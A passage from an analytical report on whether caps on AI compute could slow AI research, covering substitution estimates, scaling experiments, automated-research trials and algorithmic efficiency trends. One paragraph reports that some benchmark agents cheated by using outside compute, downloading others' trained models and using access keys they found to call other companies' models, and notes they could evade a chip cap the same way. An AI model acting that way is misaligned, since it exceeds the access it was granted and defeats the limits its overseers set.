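They then compared each company with itself over time, so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the result. This gave a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if it were a strong substitute for labour.

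The same behaviour looks very different if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu define this number as:

E = xK/T

T is the compute used in the company's largest training run, and x is how many times smaller an experiment can be while still showing the company what it needs to learn. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run are enough, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs rT/x, where r is the price per unit of compute. If chips become ten times cheaper while training runs grow a thousandfold and x stays the same, an experiment costs a hundred times more.

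Experiments in this sense became more expensive faster than researchers did, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. People do that with things they can't easily replace. To estimate σ under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The estimated σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

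In the previous section's model, the two results lead to opposite conclusions about whether a regulator can slow research by limiting compute. If a developer has a thousand times today's labour, and compute and labour have equal weight, halving its experiment compute slows research by less than 1% when σ is 2.58 and by half when σ is zero.

### How much the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations on parts of the data and with other methods. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty but are unreliable with only four companies.

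| Data or method | σ between labour and raw compute | σ between labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to correct for outside influences | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

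They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the raw-compute results vary more than that suggests. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. The estimate for the years since 2020, the period most like the present, is too imprecise to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

The near-frontier estimates look more stable, but they use data in which research compute is always a third of training compute, so K/T never changes. Unless x changed, this would mean that every company ran the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

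Because K is T divided by three, training compute appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. That leaves headcount to be explained, and the estimated σ reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices once training compute is held constant. The calculation contains no separate information about how many experiments anyone ran. Having training compute on both sides also helps explain why the equation appears to account for 98% of the variation in compute per employee.

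If companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments per researcher as each experiment became more expensive, they were substituting labour for experiments more than the estimate implies. If they ran more, the case that labour and experiments are complements would be stronger. Only companies' internal records of experiments could show which happened.

The assumed ratio of one to three also conflicts with the spending data. Whitfill and Wu measured training compute from published models, so their measure is close to Epoch's measure of final runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent over nine times as much on the rest of its research compute as on final runs, whereas the assumed ratio implies a third as much. The figure is about seven times for Z.ai and about three and a half times for MiniMax.

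This kind of error is harmless if it stays the same over time, because multiplying K by a fixed number changes only the constant in the equation. Comparing each company with itself also removes fixed differences between companies. But if research compute grew faster or slower than training compute, the error would distort both values of σ. Nobody has published a series of figures that would show whether the two grew at different rates.

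Another objection is that the raw-compute version ignores better software. If more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, the effective price of research compute fell even faster than the rental price, and companies responded to that fall less strongly than it seems. Correcting for this would bring the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1, but not below 1 on its own. The correction would not change the near-frontier version, in which better software does not add experiments.

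The method also assumes that companies can buy as much labour and compute as they want at the going price. But Nvidia dominates the chip market, and a company that is doubling in size cannot hire and train good researchers instantly. Suppose a developer's managers believe that doubling the research staff would raise output by 50% and doubling its chips would raise it by 18%. If the company could buy both freely, it would spend about two and a half times as much on staff as on chips. If it instead spends several times as much on chips as on staff, either the managers are wrong or something other than price is limiting hiring.

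Whitfill and Wu list several of these weaknesses, and also note that they treat all labour as equal in quality. Their one argument against the raw-compute version is that, if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, but σ changed enormously. This shows that something is wrong with the raw-compute version, but not that the alternative is right. When two equations both leave out something important, adding a variable can make the error larger.

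This study therefore does not determine the value of σ. It is more useful for showing that the disagreement over substitution is largely about how big experiments have to be.

Spending data are more informative about the weight of compute, α in the model. If a company divides its money between labour and compute to get the most research for it, the share it spends on compute equals α. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. If salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, it spent about $1.75 billion on staff, compared with $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs. Compute's share is then 72%, well above the usual assumption of 50%. With ρ at −0.2, this lowers the maximum acceleration from unlimited labour from 32-fold to about fivefold. The calculation still assumes that companies buy labour and compute freely, and some of the $4.5 billion was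 spent on things other than experiments.

### Returns to research effort

Even if labour and compute are good substitutes, progress accelerates on its own only if the returns to research effort are high enough. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates these returns, r. If doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. In Ord's equation, r is λ divided by β, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

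The study covered three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each, it used the number of published papers to measure research effort and compared the growth in that number with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include values below 1.

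Ho and Whitfill explain that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models depend on residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research behind these models. The data on software are also poor, because they give only one average rate of improvement for each field, which cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

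Their alternative measure uses OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

r = g_A / [εg_K + (1−ε)g_L]

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, compute and labour, and ε is the weight of compute, estimated from spending shares at about two-thirds. Efficiency improved about threefold a year, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff grew 2.3-fold. The formula requires these rates in logarithmic units, which are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, and gives an r of about 0.96. This measure is incomplete too, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

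These values of r apply when labour and compute grow together. If AI labour grows while the chips stay fixed, only labour's weight of one third counts, so Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's data becomes 0.3. By these estimates, a fixed stock of chips would prevent an explosion even if labour and compute were not strict complements.

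However, dividing r by three assumes that better software does not reduce the compute experiments need. If it reduced that compute proportionally, as in the feedback model, the original values of r would apply, and progress on a fixed stock of chips could accelerate by itself under most of the central estimates.

If labour and compute combine with σ equal to 1, halving experiment compute reduces research effort by 37% when compute has a weight of two-thirds, and by 29% when the weights are equal. These percentages are the same however much labour a developer has.

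### Whether AI has already sped up research

Anthropic's automation figures are the most direct company evidence of AI's growing role in research. Its index of work that AI completes under high-level supervision reached 26% within months. Better models are a more likely cause than simply buying more chips, since agents need few chips to run, though Anthropic used a great deal of compute to develop those models.

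The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If AI systems take on a quarter of the tasks while experiments remain the bottleneck, the index rises but the pace of research hardly changes. Anthropic's compute spending would also have about doubled over the same six months or so at its usual rate of growth, so any speed-up in that period could have come from added compute, automation, or something else.

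Ho and Whitfill's weights roughly suggest that a year of Anthropic's spending growth would add more to research effort than all the help from Claude. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported is accurate and applies to all research labour, a weight of one-third on labour implies that research effort would rise by a factor of 1.6. A year of spending growth would buy four times as much experiment compute if experiments kept their share of the budget and chip prices did not change. That would raise research effort by a factor of 2.5.

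Outsiders would therefore find it hard to detect an acceleration caused by AI while compute is growing this fast. If ideas also get harder to find, a developer needs rapidly growing research effort just to keep improving its software at a constant rate. Steady progress could mean that AI systems contribute little, or that they contribute a lot and the problems have become harder.

Company revenue does not resolve this either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic earned about $14 million and OpenAI about $6.5 million per employee in 2026, more than any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Epoch suggests that productivity gains from AI could partly explain the rapid growth in these figures. But both companies sell the output of rented chips, so revenue per employee also rises when they rent more chips per employee.

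A developer's internal budget would be more informative, because it would show how managers divide research money between experiments and running AI researchers as AI labour becomes cheaper. The share spent on experiments should grow if labour and experiments are complements, and shrink if they are substitutes. A regulator that could require companies to report this split would learn, before imposing a limit on experiment compute, how much the limit was likely to achieve.

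Ho and Whitfill think that statistical analysis of past company data has revealed most of what it can, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful algorithms each researcher finds. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, limiting experiment compute would do little to slow research. Random assignment would also avoid the main weakness of company data, which is that compute, staff and the size of training runs all grew together.

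They also propose training models at many sizes to check whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones. They would like to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, since an explosion would be less likely if most past progress came from data. They do not expect experiments to settle everything. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford.

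## Experiments on whether small-scale research carries over to large models

Several groups have run small versions of the scaling experiment that Ho and Whitfill propose. If researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones using small tests, a limit on large clusters restricts the final training run but not research. Researchers who also need larger tests, like the 2,000-chip one in the earlier example, need machines that officials can find.

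### How small runs predict large ones

Researchers seldom judge a method by a single small run. They train a series of models of increasing size and measure each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word. Then they fit a curve, called a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A and α come from the fit, and a larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. By extending the curve, researchers can forecast the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

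Researchers compare two methods by measuring how many times as much compute the old one needs to reach the same loss as the new one. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. If both methods have the same α, the gain is the same at every size, and one small-scale comparison can measure it. If the new method has a larger α, its gain grows with compute, so a small test understates the gain at larger sizes. The method may even look harmful until the models are large enough.

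### Which improvements grew with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which past improvements gave larger gains at larger scale. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The experiments used a tiny Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and swapped one component at a time for an older or newer counterpart. The gains were small. Moving the step that rescales numbers inside the network reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied, undoing four of the changes together would have increased the compute needed by a factor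 of 3.55, but the actual increase was a factor of 1.33.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. A version with the four old components (α = 0.089) improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one (α = 0.093). They also trained LSTMs, the networks that many language researchers used before the Transformer, and found a much lower α of 0.067. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 times as much to match a Transformer with a lower loss. The fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about sixfold for every hundredfold increase in its compute.

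At 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023, the extended curves show a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, smaller innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the remaining gap to 22,000.

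### Where the 90% figure comes from

People in forum debates cite this work as showing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The research group's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 91%, based on an extrapolation to 2 × 10²³ operations. The current version of the paper gives 88% at the 2023 level.

That 88% is a share of the logarithm of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Using logarithms is the usual way to divide up factors that multiply. Measured against the full 22,000-fold estimate, the same two changes account for about 72%.

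The extrapolation is also very long. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the extrapolation extends the curves by a factor of more than 60,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress across that range, so the qualitative result is more reliable than the exact percentage.

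The share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the model, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Using the sevenfold figure and counting it as scale-dependent would raise the share to about 97%.

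The benefits of the Transformer grew with compute, but this doesn't mean that discovering it required much compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured the growth in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. The growth therefore doesn't by itself support one linkpost commenter's conclusion that a software-only intelligence explosion is unlikely, or would at least be quite slow.

The result is better evidence about caps on training compute. Forethought notes that, using the paper's earlier numbers, a 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if training compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations. Such a cap would have removed most of the benefit of past ideas, but researchers could still have had those ideas, and anyone who exceeded the cap could then have obtained the benefit. A developer that spent years collecting scale-dependent methods on small models could make a very large jump with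 its first large training run.

### Two small models and a large claim

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He bases this on a study he co-wrote, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The study divides techniques into compute-independent ones, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly large models.

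Sanderson and colleagues tested five techniques on two small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps, although the full-size version of the code they used needs about 600,000 to converge. A gain above 1 means the technique saved compute.

| Technique | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
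|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (rescales numbers inside the network) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (reduces memory traffic) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word looks back at only some earlier words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

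The last two rows rise with size, as the classification predicts, but neither reaches 1, so in the experiment these techniques became less harmful without becoming useful. The combined gain from the supposedly independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and Josephson's essay quotes only the higher figure.

The published numbers also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the unmodified model's 3.542. By the study's definition, those losses imply a gain above 1, but the published gain is 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping in a model that takes about eight hours to train.

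Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but he does not show a calculation. The study's estimates from earlier papers give a lower share. The estimated gain is a factor of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, compared with about 1.7 each for rotary embeddings and layer normalization. On a logarithmic scale, compute-dependent advances therefore account for 86% to 89% of the total gain, close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure.

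The low end of the Transformer estimate comes from the paper that introduced the architecture, in which a model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations beat the best older systems. One H100 could complete that run in about three hours at the 30% efficiency assumed earlier. Most of the Transformer's eventual value may have depended on scale, but a twentyfold gain was already visible with this little compute.

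### What published innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured the compute used to discover 36 innovations that went into the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded hardware capacity, meaning how many operations the researchers' chips could perform per second.

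The table converts some of his estimates into H100s, again assuming 30% efficiency for the hours.

| Innovation | Total operations | H100-hours | Hardware capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into fragments) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 37 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler form of layer normalization) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 128 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 582 | 2.6 |
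| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many chips) | Negligible | Negligible | 51 |

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

An eight-chip cap allows even more computation than it seems to, because chips can run all year. Eight H100s at 30% efficiency perform about 7.5 × 10²² operations in a year, enough for 75 of the small overnight tests. Such a cap also rules out some innovations that a laboratory with eight chips would have little use for, such as ZeRO, which coordinates thousands of chips.

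The weakest point in Barnett's method is its reliance on papers, which describe experiments that worked. He acknowledges that his totals leave out failed attempts, the earlier research behind each idea, and later tests at larger sizes. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute for purposes other than final training runs, which suggests that the omissions are large. But they would have to be very large to change the conclusion for the ideas that needed the least compute. Even if the Transformer's inventors had used a hundred times as much compute on failures as on the published models, eight H100s could have done all of the work in about three weeks.

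Barnett also counts every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of their reconstructed progress to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the Transformer is among the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop. Weighting the list by importance would therefore make a cap on experiments look even less effective.

The trend is more favourable to hardware control. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. If this growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels could slow progress. But researchers may be using larger clusters because they have them. Barnett expects that they would adapt to a cap, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest the same.

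### When the small test is wrong

Finding an idea with little compute is not enough if a developer has to risk its flagship training run on it. A small test can mislead about how large a gain is, or whether there is one at all.

In the best-known case, researchers at OpenAI used small runs in 2020 to derive a scaling law for dividing a growing compute budget between model size and data. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute should make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute.

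At 10²⁰ operations, the two rules give almost equally good models, so nobody training at that size would have noticed the error from the results. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the old rule wastes computation by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 46 at 10²⁵. Later work attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the runs, and partly to how the researchers counted parameters and a badly chosen training setting. More careful small experiments could have corrected the last two problems.

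Improvements to training data may mislead in the other direction. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined seven years of public model designs with seven years of public data sets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. On a set of fairly easy test questions, data improvements from 2019 to 2025 raised efficiency 12-fold, and model improvements raised it 3.7-fold.

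This could mean that automated researchers can discover a lot with little compute, since testing a data set mostly means training a model on it and checking the score. However, Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from messier data. Forethought cites another paper in which filtering data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. An agent that selected data by testing it on small models could therefore make the large model worse.

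Patel and Han also point out that many model improvements kept training stable and fast as models and clusters grew, and were never meant to reduce the number of operations. Training can break down at large scale in ways that small runs don't reproduce, so a researcher without a large cluster has no easy way to show that a fix works.

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Forethought finds no clean measurement of how those gains change with model size. It suspects the gains depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving much earlier. If so, small models would be poor places to test some of the most valuable current research.

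The size of a test therefore matters more than whether small tests work in general. Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading company, which he thinks is enough to identify compute-dependent ideas without frontier runs. A hundred H100s perform about 8 × 10²² operations in a month, less than a thousandth of a flagship run of 10²⁶. If Josephson is right, this helps explain why leading companies have an advantage over university laboratories, but it also means that caps on the largest clusters would do little to slow research, because a regulator would have to control clusters of a hundred chips.

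### Automated researchers on small budgets

Human researchers made all of these discoveries, and AI agents may need more compute or less. The available trials test what agents produce on modest budgets.

Agents do well when a program can score each attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents beat expert humans, including at optimizing the training of models about the size of GPT-2. In work like this, an agent can try many small changes and keep the ones that raise the score.

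*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. An agent gets ten hours on one H100 to make a small model, trained only to predict text, good at a particular test. Those ten chip-hours are about 1% of what the small overnight test used. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

Newer agents have come closer to matching developers' official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which scores 4.5 before further training and 44.8 in its developer's official version. OpenAI's Codex agent trained the model to a score of 27.5 when running on GPT-5.5 and 36.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex beat the official version at calling software functions, 93.5 to 84, but did far worse on open-ended questions, 13.6 to 49.2.

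The benchmark fixes the chip budget, so the improvement from one GPT model to the next is evidence that skill limited the agents more than chips did. Several systems also raised scores by organising the agent's work better, which supports the same conclusion. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two of them. One keeps alternative data experiments in a tree and records reusable findings, and the other separates planning, training and evaluation into explicit steps. The remaining gap to the official models is harder to interpret because their developers were not restricted to one chip for ten hours.

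Some agents cheated by using compute from outside the budget. They downloaded models that someone else had already trained, or used access keys they found to generate training data with other companies' models. Agents could get around a cap on a laboratory's own chips in the same way if they can use outside models.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave each of two agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of a different unpublished paper, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and further credit for renting chips. The papers' authors helped set budgets large enough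 for a substantial answer.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken chip rentals and running hundreds of experiments. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

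Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it, so a lack of compute did not stop them. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research like this rather than on raising well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on raising scores, agents are closer to automating it than these rejections suggest, and the number of experiments they can run matters more.

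A moderate compute cap would probably have changed little for open-ended work in these trials. That could change as agents' judgement improves. An agent that recognised when a test was too small to reject an idea would run larger tests and use more of its compute budget. It might also waste fewer experiments, so better judgement could raise or lower the demand for chips. To find out which, researchers could give the same agents one, ten and a hundred chips, repeat the trial with each new generation of models, and check whether the methods the agents find still work in a much larger model.

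## How fast better algorithms shrink the compute that a given capability needs

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed compute cap restricts them less over time. How long the cap stays useful depends mainly on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. Published estimates of that rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### How researchers measure efficiency

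If developers can train a model with 10²⁴ operations this year that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ last year, efficiency has tripled. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's February 2026 guide, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two ways to estimate the rate. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line to the falling requirement. The other is to write an equation that links capability, compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. Both methods are limited because companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

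Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI, using updated data, now gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho also acknowledges that the equation treated all developers as equally good at any one time, which a critic has argued could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The study covers only pretraining.

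Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by building a longer yardstick. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale for the ability of models and the difficulty of tests. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. They then related ability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The variable k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in training compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer whose algorithms and data stayed the same would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to match one year's gain, so efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

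The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and Ho and his co-authors can't explain the difference. Their full range is 1 (no gain) to 50. The equation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains in small training runs.

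### Why catching up is cheaper

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The estimate covers only catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some developer has reached it. Frontier progress, which is how much new methods improve the best models at a given level of compute, is harder to measure because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with amounts of compute that nobody tried them with.

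There are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. Followers know that the capability is possible, and often know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can train on the leader's output to gain most of its model's abilities with little compute, though they can't learn how to surpass that model this way. The leader may also have used more compute than necessary, making up for mediocre methods with a huge training run.

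For each level of a combined benchmark score, MIRI estimated how fast the compute needed to reach it fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median estimate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high estimate on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Removing both left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stand. Developers of newer models may train them specifically for the benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute when they answer. The two sides' forecasts for the following year were closer than the argument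 suggested. The MIRI author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all training, including what happens after pretraining. IFP writes that the rate may be "at least 10x per year", which matches Epoch's central guess, but "at least" is stronger than Epoch's interval supports. IFP explains in a footnote what its figure includes, but not how anyone measured it.

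A tenfold yearly gain would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design alone could explain that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, and comparing the two directly implies a smaller gain of two- to fivefold a year.

The lower estimates agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists three between three- and fourfold, but one is Ho's figure for pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one concerns the cost of running models. For a cap meant to keep a capability from spreading, the relevant rate is catch-up, so the low estimates are probably too optimistic.

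### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a capability initially needs 100,000 chips and a regulator caps everyone at 1,000. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the capability needs 100,000/gᵗ chips after t years. That number falls to 1,000 after ln 100/ln g years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until training costs a hundredth as much, with cheaper chips | Years until 1,000 chips are enough if automation doubles the rate |
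|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The third column adds better hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year since 2023. This matters where money is the barrier, but it doesn't weaken a cap on operations, or a cap on chips if officials convert every chip into H100 equivalents. A cap on the number of chips alone would weaken with each new generation.

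The last column assumes that automated research doubles the rate of progress in logarithmic terms, so a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold, and all the times halve. If chips also get cheaper, the cost in the tenfold row falls to a hundredth in about 11 months. At the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, 1,000 chips would be enough after five months in the threefold row and about ten weeks in the tenfold row.

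Developers can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A run that lasts a year instead of three months needs a quarter as many. This brings the date forward by another 1.3 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or by 0.6 years if it grows tenfold each year.

However, these rates come from years when developers were rapidly adding compute. If a cap on compute also limited experiments, it would slow the algorithmic discoveries that weaken the cap. How much it would slow them depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments, which the economic models and company data do not settle.

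A regulator could keep the capability out of reach by lowering the cap as efficiency rises. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a cap just under 100,000 chips would have to drop below 10,000 after one year and below 100 after three. By then the cap would apply to universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to find clusters that fit in a single room.

### Relative leads last longer than absolute caps

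*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets better results from the compute they already have. If all developers use the same algorithms, the one with the most compute will keep reaching new capabilities first, even as earlier ones spread to others.

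The Rosetta Stone equation gives a rough estimate of how far ahead such a lead puts a developer in time. With the same algorithms, a developer with ten times its rival's training compute is ahead by k ln 10, or about 0.39 points, however good the algorithms become. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so this lead equals about eight months of progress. IFP puts the US advantage over China at about ten times the compute and about eight months of capability. The match is partly luck, since estimates from the three Llama families range from six to ten months and the lead also depends on talent, secrecy and copying.

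Faster progress would shorten the lead in time without reducing the lead in ability. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same 0.39 points would amount to a lead of only four months. A government that wanted the lead to gain time for safety work would get half as much time from the same advantage in chips.

The lead that Pilz and colleagues describe shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits. It disappears if the leader publishes its model's weights or a spy steals them. It grows if the leader keeps its methods secret or increases its spending faster than others do. Expensive training data may also help leaders. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs, and a follower can't get that data from published papers.

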